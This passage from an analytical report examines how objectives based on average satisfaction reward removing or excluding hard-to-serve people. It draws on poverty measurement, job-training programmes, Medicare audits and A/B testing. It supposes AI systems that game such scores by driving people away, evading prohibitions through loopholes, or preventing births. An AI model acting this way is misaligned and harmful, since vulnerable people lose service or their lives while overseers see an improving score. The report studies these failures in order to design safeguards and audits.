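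Centres had plenty of room to choose, since fewer than 5 percent of eligible people took part each year. Researchers in Tennessee estimated that 61.6 percent of participants would have found work if eligible people had joined at random, compared with the 70.7 percent who did. The gap is consistent with "cream skimming", in which staff pick the applicants most likely to succeed, but the estimate can't separate the choices of staff from those of the people themselves. Barnow and Smith cite later work showing that many people with little schooling never joined because they had not heard of the programme.

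Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996), in *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, avoided much of this problem by looking only at people who had applied. They studied a centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, the only one of 16 in a national experiment with reliable records on every applicant. They predicted each applicant's earnings over the following 18 months, and compared the predictions for those who got through to the experiment with the predictions for those who did not. The caseworkers favoured the least employable applicants, the opposite of what the score rewarded. The study found only weak evidence that they chose the people who would gain most from training.

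The researchers attribute this to a "social worker mentality", a wish to help the people worst off, which they had noticed in their dealings with the staff. They also suggest that the caseworkers might have favoured hard cases even more without the performance standards. The finding is therefore compatible with the incentive having some effect that a stronger motive outweighed. It comes from a single centre, and some applicants may have dropped out for reasons unrelated to the staff.

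Risk adjustment may have helped the caseworkers follow their preferences. Most states used a federal statistical model that lowered a centre's targets if its trainees had poor prospects or the local economy was weak. The Workforce Investment Act, which replaced the programme in 2000, dropped the automatic adjustment. A survey by the Department of Labor's Chicago office then found that sign-ups were at half their earlier level. Some local areas had become "selective in whom they will be accountable for", partly by not officially registering people who might lower the results. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) quotes a 2002 federal report which concluded that the need to meet targets might be the driving factor in deciding who got services.

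The change in behaviour would be expected if adjustment had been protecting people with poor prospects. But the new programme was still starting up and differed in other ways, and the evidence comes from officials' reports, not a comparison of applicants.

Barnow and Smith reviewed seven studies of whether good short-term results go with real gains from training, and only one found a consistently positive relationship. There is therefore little evidence that centres that skimmed were efficiently picking the people whom training helped most. Heckman and colleagues attribute the weak relationship to standards that reward the level people reach instead of how much the programme improves it, so a trainee who would have found a job anyway raises the score as much as one who needed the course.

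### Counting the value of a birth prevented

*The Economic Aspects of Slowing Population Growth* (1966), by the RAND Corporation economist Stephen Enke, compares two ways of raising income per head in poor countries. Enke imagines a country of 5 million people with a national output of $500 million, or $100 each. If the country invests $500,000 a year for ten years in factories that return 15 percent, its annual output ends up $750,000 higher, a rise of 0.15 percent.

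If the country spends the same money on contraception at $1 per participant, half a million people can take part each year. Enke assumes that each of them would otherwise have had 0.15 children a year, so the programme prevents 750,000 births in ten years, or 15 percent of the starting population. This is a hundred times 0.15 percent, so he calls contraception a hundred times more effective. Other plausible assumptions give ratios from 50 to 250.

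The factories raise income per head by producing more, and the contraception raises it by leaving fewer people to share the output. Enke also asks what preventing one birth is worth to a government that wants more output for "those alive today". Assuming an average income of $100 and a discount rate of 15 percent a year, he values what a child consumes before the age of 15 at $280. As an adult, the child would produce $840 more than they consumed, but this surplus comes so late that discounting reduces it to $17. Preventing the birth is therefore worth $263, about 2.6 years of average income.

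This second calculation uses the person-affecting rule that counts only people alive at a set date, so the child counts only as a cost to everyone else. An infant's death soon after birth would free almost as much consumption for others as preventing the birth, much as a poverty rate falls when poor people die. Enke proposed nothing of the kind. He wrote that free societies could slow population growth only as far as adults wanted fewer children and volunteered to take part.

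Enke did want to pay people to have fewer children. He thought a government could afford bonuses of $30 a year, about four months' consumption per person, for women who avoided pregnancy, and up to $260 for a man who had a vasectomy. In a letter to a newspaper columnist, he went further and called some system of financial bonuses and penalties for parents "ultimately inevitable". A family that depended on such payments might not feel very free to refuse.

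American support for birth control abroad began before Enke's figures reached the White House. *How Foundations Got the U.S. Government Invested in International Population Control* (Merchant, 2016) describes how foundations paid for research linking lower birth rates to faster growth, including an influential 1958 study. In 1963 President Kennedy offered other countries help with family planning. Merchant argues that Americans had worried mainly about the growing power of poorer countries and the spread of communism, and that the foundations' leaders knew their programmes had to appear to serve the people of those countries. Income per head may have appealed to these leaders partly because it supported a policy they already wanted.

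In April 1965, Komer cited Enke's hundredfold ratio to President Johnson in *Memorandum From Robert Komer of the National Security Council Staff* and suggested using foreign aid as an incentive for poor countries to make a major effort to reduce births. A covering note called it "a hard dollar and cents argument". In a public remark quoted by Big Think, Johnson later claimed that less than five dollars invested in population control was worth a hundred invested in growth. This ratio is smaller than Enke's, and it is unclear where Johnson got it.

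The economists Peter Bauer and Julian Simon objected that income per head leaves out the value of the lives prevented. If a couple with $100 each have a baby who earns nothing, the family's income per head falls from $100 to $67, even if all three are glad of the birth. The objection undermines the claim that a birth prevented is worth $263, because that sum omits the value of the child's life. It doesn't count against contraception for couples who want it, since they benefit whatever happens to the average.

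Simon also disputed the economics. *Population Growth Economic Growth Foreign Aid* compares population growth and income in places with a shared history but different economic systems. In 1970, for example, the population grew 2.4 percent a year in China and 2.2 percent in Taiwan, so population growth can hardly explain why Taiwan became so much richer. A few pairs of countries can't show that births have no effect on income, but they make a ratio of a hundred to one look much less reliable.

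### Why some agents dropped people and others didn't

In the heart study, control over admission made a difference. Under the same report cards, hospitals treated healthier bypass patients but had no healthier mix of heart attack patients, whom they could not turn away. An AI system that sorts applications or books appointments would have control over whom it serves, as the surgeons did. One that answers whoever contacts it would have less control, though it could still serve people so badly that they left.

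The Corpus Christi caseworkers had that control and used it to help the people who lowered their score. Professional norms are the most likely explanation, but surgeons have strong professional norms too. The surgeons had more at stake personally, because the report cards named them, while the training awards went to a centre's budget. None of these studies separates the effect of norms from that of personal stakes.

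A developer could try to train an AI system to prefer hard cases, as the caseworkers did. But the caseworkers brought that preference to the job, and the score affected only their employer's income. Reinforcement learning on a satisfaction score changes the system's own dispositions, so a preference that kept lowering the score would tend to weaken unless something else in training maintained it. The AI system might be safer than a surgeon in one respect. If it maximises an expected average, it has no reputation to protect and no reason to avoid someone only because their results are hard to predict.

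Risk adjustment would probably protect people less well from an AI system than from a surgeon. The adjustment can use only what the operator records, such as age, diagnosis or type of account. A system that has exchanged hundreds of messages with a customer may be able to predict that customer's next rating far more accurately than the adjustment can, and could do so for every customer at once.

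## Changing the objective so that removal does not pay

Risk adjustment keeps the average but corrects it for the kind of people a service takes on. A designer can also change the objective itself. Removing a dissatisfied person raises the average in two ways. Their low score drops out of the calculation, and their resources go to other people. Most fixes address the missing score but not the reallocated resources.

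### Keeping removed people in the count

Economists ran into the same problem in poverty statistics. A poverty rate is usually the share of living people whose income is below some line, so it falls when a poor person dies. *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement* (Kanbur and Mukherjee, 2003) finds the same fault in measures that also record how far below the line people are. Economists now call this the mortality paradox, and it can distort policy. *Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox* (Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere, 2012) describes a government that can give poor old people either money or free health care. The money lowers the poverty rate among the old, while the health care raises it because more poor people live to be old.

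Kanbur and Mukherjee propose keeping people in the poverty statistics after they die. They define a "relevant set" of everyone born within one normal lifespan of today, which they put at around 80 years. Someone who dies at 50 therefore stays in the count for another 30 years. They admit the exact figure is arbitrary, but without a cut-off, deaths from poverty in the Middle Ages would count towards poverty today.

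*Integrating mortality into poverty measurement through the Poverty-Adjusted Life Expectancy* (Baland, Cassan and Decerf, 2025) shows the paradox with a small example. In each of two societies, one poor child and one child who isn't poor are born every year. People who aren't poor live four years, while poor people live one year in society A and three in society B. At any time, one of the five people alive in A is poor, compared with three of the seven in B. The poverty rate is therefore 20 percent in A and 43 percent in B, so A looks better because its poor people die sooner.

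If the count includes everyone born in the past four years, each society has eight people, and the economist has to assign incomes to those who have died. If the poor who died are assigned incomes below the line, the poverty rate is four in eight in both societies. If they are assigned incomes above it, the rate is one in eight in A and three in eight in the other, so A looks better again.

### Choosing a value for the dead

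One option is to keep counting the dead, at the income they had when alive. Lefebvre and colleagues object that an epidemic among the poor would then leave measured poverty unchanged, even though its victims had lost years they wanted to live. They propose instead using the income at which a person would be indifferent between living on and dying. For Belgium, they estimate this at 284 euros a year, compared with a poverty line of 10,236 euros.

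The income assigned to the missing people has a large effect on the poverty rate. Among Belgians aged 60 or over, the ordinary poverty rate was 20.8 percent. Adding the missing people at their past incomes raised it to 21.7 percent, and adding them at 284 euros raised it to 29.0 percent. In Wallonia, women were poorer than men by the first two measures, but men were poorer by the third because men die younger.

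Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2016), in *FGT Old-Age Poverty Measures and the Mortality Paradox*, repeated the exercise for 11 European countries. In Estonia, where the poorest men at age 60 could expect to live 11.7 more years and the richest 21.6, using past incomes raised the rate by 1.7 percentage points and using the indifference income raised it by 14.

The same choice arises with satisfaction. Suppose an operator keeps a removed person in the average at an assigned value *v*. The number of people stays at *n*, so removal changes the average by

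(*v* − *s* + λ*r*) / *n*

Removal therefore raises the score whenever the person's net contribution, *s* − λ*r*, is below *v*. The threshold for removal is now the assigned value instead of the average. The table shows the results for the two earlier groups of four people who share 100 units, with the gains to the others calculated in full.

| Value assigned to the removed person | Average if the unresponsive person is removed | Average if the high-upkeep person is removed |
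|---|---|---|
| None (dropped from the count) | 13.2 → 17.3 | 12 → 17.3 |
| Their last recorded satisfaction | 13.2 → 13.5 | 12 → 16.0 |
| 0 | 13.2 → 13.0 | 12 → 13.0 |
| −5 | 13.2 → 11.7 | 12 → 11.7 |

If people who die are still counted at their last recorded satisfaction, a death does not lower the average, so removing anyone who uses resources raises it. Counting them at zero corresponds to the indifference income if zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad. This protects the unresponsive person but not the high-upkeep person, whose net contribution is −4. Protecting both requires a value below −4, but a system with that objective would also have a reason to keep people alive at a satisfaction of −3, whether or not they wanted to go on living.

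Excluded people are still alive, so an operator could ask them how they are doing and include their answers in the score. If the person at 5 moves to another service and reaches 7 there, the score rises, as it should. If the operator can't find out and enters zero, the system can score higher by making it hard to leave, even for people who would be better off elsewhere.

This repair does nothing for people who are never born, since they are never counted. It may give the AI more reason to prevent births, because each new person brings a risk of an early death that would stay in the score for decades.

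### Counting years lost to early death

A designer might keep the average and subtract a separate penalty for deaths. *Too Young to Die* (Baland, Cassan and Decerf, 2021) shows how this can go wrong. Its example is a society with two newborns who aren't poor and two one-year-olds who are. The index averages the share of living people who are poor and the share of people born in the past two years who have died.

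| | Share of the living who are poor | Share who have died | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both one-year-olds alive | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One has died | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Both have died | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The second death improves the index even though the first worsens it. Each death carries the same penalty, but the second lowers the poverty rate more because fewer people are left alive. Average satisfaction among living people has the same property, so a penalty that deters the first removal may not deter a later one.

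Baland and colleagues avoid this by counting years across one population that includes the people who died early. Each year in poverty counts as 1, and each year lost to early death counts as γ (gamma). If γ is below 1, keeping a poor person alive for another year makes the index worse. They therefore argue that γ should be at least 1, since they consider a lost year at least as bad as a year in poverty.

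That is enough when a death affects nobody else. But if the dead person's resources would lift one other person out of poverty, the death replaces two poor years with one lost year, which improves the score unless γ is at least 2. If the resources would lift ten people out, γ would have to be at least 11.

The timing of the penalty also matters. Baland and colleagues propose one index that records each lost year when the person would have lived it and another that records all of them in the year of death. When an earthquake struck Haiti in 2010, the second index jumped that year and then returned to trend, while the first stayed high for years. If an AI system's training counted only the current year's result, the first index would leave out almost all of the penalty. The second would apply all of it in the year of death, when the system could still have acted differently.

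*A Transparent Index of Well Being Accounting for Mortality* (Baland, Cassan and Decerf, 2023) presents a later index, which multiplies life expectancy by 1 − θ*H*, where *H* is the poverty rate and θ (theta) is the share of a year's value lost to poverty. In Botswana, poverty fell from 34 to 30 percent between 1990 and 2000, while life expectancy fell from 64 to 46 years. Even with θ at 1, so that years in poverty count for nothing, the index falls from 42 to 32. With θ above 1, a year in poverty would count as worse than death, and shortening poor people's lives would improve the index.

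### Fixing the list of people at the start

An operator could list everyone the system serves on 1 January and score the system on those people, whatever happens to them afterwards. Medical trials often do something similar by analysing patients in the group to which they were first assigned, even if they drop out. With a fixed list, the average and the total rank options the same way.

The list stops the system from gaining just because a low scorer leaves. People on the list who die or disappear still need a value, so the table of assigned values applies here too. Like any rule that counts only people alive at a set date, the list doesn't protect people born later. It also doesn't protect people waiting to join. For example, a hospital that expects to be scored on its January list has a reason to turn difficult patients away in December.

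Most services would eventually have to redraw the list. Suppose an operator redraws it every month and gives anyone who leaves a zero until the next list. If four people are at 9, 9, 9 and 5, driving away the fourth lowers the first month's average from 8 to 6.75. Every later month's average is 9 instead of 8, so by the third month the system has gained more than it lost. A yearly list would make the penalty for a January departure much larger, but the penalty for a departure in late December would be close to zero. The Florida schools that lengthened low scorers' suspensions around test dates had a similar opportunity to time removals.

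### Comparing people with how they would have fared without the AI

A score can also measure how much better or worse off each person is than they would have been without the system. This seems fairer to people who start from a low level, and it protects some of them. It can change which option scores best only if people can enter or leave the score, or if losses count for more than gains. Otherwise, subtracting each person's baseline lowers every option's score by the same amount, so the best option stays the same.

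When people can leave, an objective that averages gains gives the system a reason to drop a different group, the people it can't help, however satisfied they are. Suppose the four people at 9, 9, 9 and 5 would have been at 8, 8, 8 and 5 without the system. Their gains are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the average gain rises from 0.75 to 1 if the fourth person leaves.

Counting losses more heavily than gains is more effective. In the high-upkeep example, four people have 12 points each, and removing one raises the other three to 17.3. Suppose each person's baseline, the score they would have had without the system, is 10 points, and that a death counts as a fall to zero. If everyone stays, the gains total 8. If the high-upkeep person dies, the others gain 22 and that person loses 10, so the death scores higher under a plain sum, at 12 to 8. It no longer scores higher if each point lost below the baseline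 counts as at least 1.4 points.

The protection fails for anyone who depends on the system to stay alive, such as a patient kept alive by a medical AI system. If the high-upkeep person would have died without the system, their baseline is zero, and a death now is no loss compared with that baseline. The combined gain is then 18 if this person lives and 22 if they die, however heavily the objective weights losses.

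The designer also has to define "without the AI". It could mean that nobody ever switched the system on, which becomes harder to imagine the longer people have relied on it. It could also mean that the system does nothing from today on. But once the system has driven someone away, doing nothing leaves them away, so their absence no longer counts as a loss against the next day's baseline.

Both versions depend on predictions about people's lives. Lefèbvre and colleagues found that changes in mortality leave their adjusted poverty measures unchanged only if the incomes assigned to the dead match what those people would have had. These predictions are hard to make, and an AI system that made them itself could raise its score by predicting that people would have fared badly without it.

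Baland and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, reject assigning the dead their predicted incomes, even when the predictions are accurate. They imagine equal numbers of poor men and poor women, where only the women would escape poverty in the next period if they lived. A measure that uses predicted incomes shows the same poverty whether all the men die or all the women do, though the survivors are poor only in the second case. Baland and colleagues would instead count an early death as a loss in itself. Decerf (2022), in *Normative Indicators Combining Poverty and Mortality*, separates valuing length of life for its own sake from correcting poverty figures for the people who are missing. A safeguard against removal needs the first, because a penalty for a death that depends on how satisfied the person would have been is lowest for the people who are hardest to satisfy.

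People who would not have existed without the system have no baseline. A system that affects when couples have children also affects which children are born, so it could leave much of the next generation out of the comparison.

### Moving to a total or a low critical level

Adding satisfaction up instead of averaging it lowers the satisfaction level below which the objective rewards removing someone from the average to zero, or to the critical level if there is one. A total still rewards removing people whose resources would give others more satisfaction than they get themselves. A positive critical level also rewards removing people who get more satisfaction than others would get from their resources, if the difference is smaller than the critical level.

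A waiting list can undo much of the protection that a total provides. Suppose a clinic has room for four patients, whose satisfaction scores are 9, 9, 9 and 5, and the next person in the queue would score 9 if admitted. Giving the fourth patient's place to the newcomer raises the total from 32 to 36. With a long queue of easily satisfied patients, a total over the people being served would reward turning away nearly everyone an average would. If the total also counted the people in the queue, the swap would raise it only if the place made more difference to the newcomer than to the fourth patient.

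### Giving weight to groups

The newcomers could also be future AI systems with wellbeing of their own. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, considers systems that produce far more wellbeing than humans do from the same resources. In his example, the resources that support one happy human could support ten AI lives, each with 100 times the human's wellbeing. Replacing the human with these AIs raises total and average wellbeing. It also raises a score that gives priority to the worse-off, and a critical-level score unless the level is extremely high. Each further replacement raises these scores again, so a world with no humans left scores best.

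Some person-affecting views avoid this conclusion because they decline to rank populations with different members. Hong wants a score that ranks replacing humanity as worse. He adds up wellbeing within each group, applies a function *g* that rises more slowly as its input grows, and then adds the results:

*g*(human wellbeing) + *g*(AI wellbeing)

Once the AI group has enormous wellbeing, adding a little more raises the score less than keeping some humans does. Humanity's share of resources depends on *g*. If *g* is a square root and AI systems are 1,000 times as efficient, the highest-scoring division gives humanity about 0.1 percent. If *g* is a logarithm, humanity gets half, because the AI systems' greater efficiency adds the same amount to the score however resources are divided.

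This rule protects humanity from extinction but doesn't protect most humans. If the available resources could support ten billion people, 0.1 percent of them would support ten million. The rule also gives no special protection to individuals within a group. If the four people in the high-upkeep example were the whole human group, removing the high-upkeep person would raise the group's total from 48 to 52, which would raise the score.

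Counting high-upkeep people as a separate group would change that. If the high-upkeep person were the group's only member, the best square-root score would be 9.6 with this person and 7.2 without. The protection therefore depends on who defines the groups. To define them, Hong suggests looking for features that help explain very large differences in wellbeing, but leaves a full theory to others. If everyone were a separate group, his view would become ordinary priority for the worse-off, which favours replacement.

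A system that could draw the groups itself could also raise its score by splitting a population, even if that made people worse off. One group with 1,000 scores 31.6, the square root of 1,000, while two groups with 490 each score a combined 44.3. Hong blocks this by refusing to rank populations that contain different groups. He accepts the awkward consequence that creating a new group through oppression doesn't make the world worse.

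He also accepts that his view can neglect a very large, badly off group. For example, a resource might either double the wellbeing of an astronomical number of people whose lives are barely worth living or create one more reasonably happy member of a tiny elite. If the large group's total wellbeing is big enough, the view can favour the elite, because the function has flattened out for the large group. He mentions averaging within a group at larger population sizes as a possible remedy, but that would bring back the incentive to remove the group's less satisfied members.

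### Adding prohibitions and leaving the score alone

Under all the repairs so far, a person is still worth keeping only if they contribute enough. Someone who believes in rights will object that a patient's claim not to be killed doesn't depend on how much satisfaction the patient gets from a hospital bed, so a better formula can't secure it. On this view, the designer should forbid the system to kill, coerce or exclude people, and let it raise its score only in ways that respect those limits.

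Hong says that such views are not obviously false, but he looks for an argument that would also persuade people who judge acts only by their consequences. Prohibitions also have practical advantages. They can protect the high-upkeep people whom a total-satisfaction score puts at risk, and they don't require anyone to decide where zero satisfaction lies or which population axiom to give up.

The objection to a prohibition is that it blocks some routes to a higher score without removing the reward. If closing the fourth person's account would raise the average from 8 to 9, so would anything else that made the person leave. A system forbidden to close accounts could still get that person to leave by answering slowly, asking for the same form three times, or praising a competitor. Similarly, if it were forbidden to coerce couples, it could still stress the drawbacks of having children whenever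 it expected a child to be hard to satisfy. Enke's proposed payments for avoiding pregnancy relied on volunteers, but the objective still counted each prevented birth as a gain.

Human institutions have often avoided hard cases without breaking the rules. Surgeons are allowed to decline risky operations, and the programme gave job-training areas the discretion they used to avoid registering weak candidates. An AI system could try many more permitted methods, on many more people, and keep the methods that raised its score.

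A designer could require a minimum standard of service, which would prevent one kind of neglect but increase the gain from removing the unresponsive person through any remaining loophole. When everyone must receive 25 of the 100 units, removing that person raises the average score by 4.8 points, compared with 4.1 without the minimum. The same minimum also makes removal raise the total score, when it otherwise would not.

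The designer could instead forbid results, for example with a rule that the system must not cause anyone to leave who would otherwise have stayed. This rule covers slow replies and needless forms used to drive people away, but someone must estimate who would have stayed, which brings back the difficulties of counterfactual baselines.

How the designer writes the prohibition into the system also matters. A large penalty for each removal works like a very low assigned value, and a big enough gain to other people can outweigh it. An absolute ban can't be outweighed, but a hospital system that had to avoid every risk of death could never schedule an operation. A workable ban needs a limit on acceptable risk, or a rule against choosing an action because it would remove someone. That rule is hard to apply to a learning system, which may have learned the action without representing any reason for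 it.

Prohibitions therefore work better when the objective gives the system less to gain by evading them. If the score is total satisfaction, removing the unresponsive person lowers it, so the system gains nothing from finding a loophole. The ban then only has to prevent the smaller number of removals that would still raise the score.

### Taking membership decisions away from the system

A different objective changes how a person's joining or leaving affects the score. An operator can instead let people, a fixed rule or a lottery decide who joins and who leaves, so that the system decides only how to serve the members.

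The heart surgery study gives some reason to think this helps, since hospitals did not end up with a healthier mix of the emergency patients they couldn't turn away after report cards were introduced. An AI system that had to serve whoever a separate office sent would be in a similar position. Unlike the other repairs, this one can protect high-upkeep people from direct exclusion even if the operator keeps the average-satisfaction score.

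A fixed rule for admissions doesn't stop a system from serving people so badly that they leave, unless training also excludes the improvement in the score that follows their departure. Distributionally robust optimisation can reduce the neglect, but a system that gets credit for departures could still gain by causing them. The operator would have to withhold that credit both during training and when choosing between versions of the system, because Krueger and colleagues showed that selection between copies can reveal an incentive that does not show up in ordinary training.

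Handing the decision to people also works only if they decide independently. Suppose an admissions committee sees a one-page summary that the AI system has written about each applicant, and the system's score depends on whom the committee admits. The system can influence admissions by choosing what to include. The committee could avoid this by getting its information from a source that isn't evaluated by the same score. Its members' own rewards would also have to be independent of the score, because a manager whose bonus depends on average satisfaction has the same reason to turn away difficult patients.

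Software that allocates transplant organs or advises couples on embryo selection affects who lives or who is born in almost everything it does. An operator can't take decisions about membership away from such a system without giving it up, so the choice of objective and prohibitions matters most for these systems.

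## Checking whether a running system is losing the people it serves badly

Whatever objective and prohibitions an operator chooses, someone has to check whether the people the system serves badly are disappearing. Average satisfaction can't show this, since their disappearance may be what is raising it. An auditor can learn a good deal from ordinary records, provided the operator saved a list of the people being served before the system could change who was on it.

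### Following everyone on the first list

The auditor takes everyone the system served on some starting date and finds out whether each person is still a user, left by choice, lost their account, died or can't be traced. Medical researchers already work this way. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, tells researchers to report how many people each group lost and why, and to separate those who dropped out from those the researchers excluded. It also recommends reporting how many people the researchers assessed for the trial and why they turned some away. An auditor needs the same figures for applicants, because a service that rejects difficult applicants will lose few difficult users later.

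The list should not depend on software that reacts to how people use the service. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a test in which the news site MSN increased the number of cards in a rotating display from 12 to 16. Engagement seemed to fall because some people used the new version so heavily that a filter mistook them for bots and dropped them from the results. Once the team fixed this, the results showed that engagement had risen. That filter removed the keenest users, but one that drops inactive accounts could just as easily remove the unhappiest.

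### Splitting a change in the average

Economists have a similar problem with productivity, since an industry's average rises when its weakest firms close, even if no firm has improved. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, split such a change into separate parts. For the users of a service, the formula is

change in average = (*S*₂ − *S*₁) + *x*(*S*₁ − *X*₁) + *e*(*E*₂ − *S*₂)

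*S*₁ and *S*₂ are the average scores of the people who stayed, before and after. *X*₁ is the leavers' average before they left, and *x* is their share of the original users. *E*₂ is the newcomers' average, and *e* is their share of the final users. The first term is the change among those who stayed, and the other two together are the change due to who is counted.

Suppose 80 of a service's 100 users have a satisfaction score of 0.9 and the other 20 have 0.4, so the average is 0.80. Ten of those 20 then leave, and the average for the remaining 90 users is 0.844. Nobody's score has changed, so the first term is zero, and the second term, 0.1 × (0.844 − 0.4) = 0.044, accounts for the whole rise. If ten new users then join at 0.9, the average reaches 0.85, and the third term accounts for the extra 0.006.

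Melitz and Polanec compare newcomers with the people who stayed, at the same date. Some older formulas compare them with an average that includes the earlier period, which overstates the newcomers' contribution by including improvements that everyone enjoyed. In data on Slovenian manufacturing, mismeasuring entry and exit this way accounted for up to 10 percentage points of productivity growth over five years.

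The formula works much better for some removals than for others, as the earlier examples with four people and 100 units of resources show.

| Who leaves | Average | Change among those who stayed | Change in who is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of the 100 users | 0.80 → 0.844 | 0 | +0.044 |
| The unresponsive person | 13.2 → 17.3 | +0.3 | +3.8 |
| The high-upkeep person | 12 → 17.3 | +5.3 | 0 |

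The high-upkeep person's score was average, so the formula counts the whole gain as better service for everyone else, and an auditor who stopped here would conclude that the operator had done well.

### What score to give a leaver

If the auditor keeps the ten leavers in the average and gives each a score of *v*, the average for the original 100 users is 0.76 + 0.1*v*. This ranges from 0.76 if the leavers score zero to 0.86 if they score 1, the highest possible score. The average started at 0.80, so the auditor can't tell whether the original users are better or worse off on average without knowing how the leavers are doing.

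Using each leaver's last score gives 0.80, which implies that leaving made no difference to anyone. Medical researchers call this method "last observation carried forward". The CONSORT guide notes that it has drawn severe criticism, because people rarely stay at the level researchers last recorded.

Counting departed users at zero is accurate for some measures. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, simulate a streaming service that starts showing advertisements between streams. Clicks per active user rise at first, by 0.32 on their measure, but the long-run effect is close to zero, at 0.02. The advertisements also drive users away, and once the calculation includes the clicks lost through departures, the change in total value over users' remaining time with the service is −0.70. The 0.02 and −0.70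 figures come from the same data, but the first leaves departed users out and the second counts them at zero. Zero is accurate for clicks because departed users make none, but it isn't accurate for satisfaction, since some people leave for something better.

The auditor can ask the people who left how satisfied they are now. Suppose six of the ten leavers now have a score of 0.7 with another service and four have 0.2. The average for the original 100 is then 0.81, slightly higher than before. The auditor should still report the four separately, because the other six raise the average enough to hide their loss. The system may also have driven those six out by serving them badly, even if they are doing well elsewhere, so the auditor has to ask why they left.

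### Comparing departures by cost to serve

To catch losses of people who are costly to serve, the auditor should also compare their departure rate with that of people who are cheap to serve. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, did this for Medicare Advantage, in which private plans provide Medicare cover. The plans must accept every eligible applicant and may not limit cover because of a person's health.

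GAO's *Medicare Advantage* (2017) looked at the 126 contracts that had lost more than 10.6 percent of their members in 2014, the median among the contracts it studied. It classed members as being in poor health if Medicare's forecast of their costs was at least twice the average. For each contract, it divided the odds of leaving among members in poor health by the odds among the rest, and it flagged the contract if this ratio was above 1.25. A contract would have a ratio of exactly 1.25 if it lost 100 of 500 members in poor health, or one for every four who stayed, and 100 of 600 healthier members, or one for every five who stayed.

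It flagged 35 of the 126 contracts. In those, the odds of leaving were on average 47 percent higher for members in poor health. Medicare adjusts its payments to plans using the same cost forecasts, so correcting for cost had not been enough to keep the two groups leaving at similar rates. In a survey of people who left, those from the flagged contracts tended to mention access to care and doctors outside the plan's network. Those from the other contracts tended to mention cost, which looks more like ordinary shopping around.

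GAO's data omit people who died, so a plan whose sickest members died because of poor care would not look worse on this measure. An auditor concerned about removal should also compare death rates between the same groups. The timing of departures may help too, since another GAO report, also titled *Medicare Advantage*, found that members in their last year of life left for traditional Medicare at more than twice the rate of other members.

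A low departure rate may mean only that people can't leave, so GAO's method would miss a plan whose sick members wanted to leave but couldn't. Kwon, Jazowski and colleagues (2025), in *Medigap Protection and Plan Switching Among Medicare Advantage Enrollees With Cancer*, followed about 180,000 members who developed cancer. Moving to traditional Medicare can be very expensive without supplementary insurance, and in most states insurers can turn down applicants who are already ill. In three states where insurers had to accept them, the yearly rate of switching rose from 2.1 percent before diagnosis to 4.7 percent afterwards. Elsewhere it went from 1.8 to 1.7 percent. People who also had Medicaid, which pays most of the costs that supplementary insurance would cover, showed no such difference between states, which makes it more likely that the insurance rules explain the difference.

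The comparison group also matters. *Disenrollment From Special Needs and Other Medicare Advantage Plans* studied people living long-term in nursing homes, who are nearly always costly to serve. In 2021–2022, 11.6 percent of those in conventional plans moved to traditional Medicare, down from 22.0 percent in 2010–2011. Over the whole period, the yearly rate for plans designed for residents of institutions stayed between 3.4 and 5.2 percent. The two kinds of plan may attract different residents, but comparison with a specialised service still gives an auditor some idea of how many departures are avoidable.

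### Experiments that count everyone assigned

Records alone can't show that the system caused a departure. To test that, the operator can randomly assign people to two versions of the system (an A/B test). The analysis should count everyone in their assigned group, whatever they do later (an intention-to-treat analysis). Averaging over only current users loses the benefit of random assignment, because the people left in the two groups are no longer comparable.

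Suppose, as in the earlier chatbot test, that ten of the less satisfied users leave the new version and nobody leaves the old one. If each version starts with the same 100 scores as above, the new version has the higher average among current users, 0.844 to 0.80. With all 100 users included, the new version's average could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.86, depending on the scores assigned to the ten who left.

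If nobody can trace the leavers, the analyst can still estimate the effect on people who would have stayed with either version, using a method the economist David Lee proposed in 2009. The analyst drops ten users from the old version's group to match the departures, once removing the ten with the lowest scores and once the ten with the highest. The old version's average becomes 0.844 in the first case and 0.789 in the second, so the new version's effect on these people lies between zero and about +0.055. This assumes that anyone who would have left the old version would also have left the new one.

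*Good Question!* (2026), a field experiment on positive feedback to people who post questions online, needed such a check because it lost 32.8 percent of the control group and 28.5 percent of one treated group, mostly because people deleted their questions. Unanswered questions were more likely to be lost, so 20.7 percent of the remaining control questions already had an answer at the start, compared with 13.8 percent in the treated group. The main results held up under Lee's bounds.

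A sample-ratio check gives an early warning of such losses. It compares the number of users who appear in each version's results with the split the operator intended. A chi-square test then shows whether chance could explain the gap. Microsoft runs this check on every A/B test before showing anyone the results, and treats a p-value below 0.0005 as a failure. About 6 percent of its A/B tests fail the check.

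The check is weak for small services. With 90 users in one group and 100 in the other, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance is about 0.47, far too high to fail the check. The same 10 percent loss would trigger Microsoft's alarm only with about 2,300 people assigned to each version. An auditor with the original lists can run a much more sensitive test by comparing departures from each group. Ten departures out of 100 in one group and none out of 100 in the other would arise by chance about once in 650 times.

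A check may also fail for a technical reason, such as faulty assignment. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018), which describes LinkedIn's methods, recommends running the check separately on first-time and returning users. An imbalance among first-time users points to faulty assignment, while one only among returning users suggests that the versions changed who came back. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on whether talking to an AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories, shows how to handle technical failures. In its second study, only 2.8 percent of participants dropped out, but the rate was higher in one condition. Eight of the 26 dropouts had never received a message from the AI because of a software error. The rates still differed after everyone who had that error was excluded, at 3.7 percent in one condition and under 1 percent in the other two.

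A test can pass the check on people and still have a changing denominator. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) calls this a metric sample ratio mismatch. When MSN tried opening links in a new browser tab, the average load time of its home page rose by 8.3 percent, although the page was no slower. Readers no longer needed the back button to return to the page, so the fast reloads it used to cause dropped out of the average, and total page loads fell by 7.8 percent. The paper recommends always reporting a ratio's numerator and denominator beside the ratio. For an average satisfaction score, that means publishing total satisfaction and the number of people as well.

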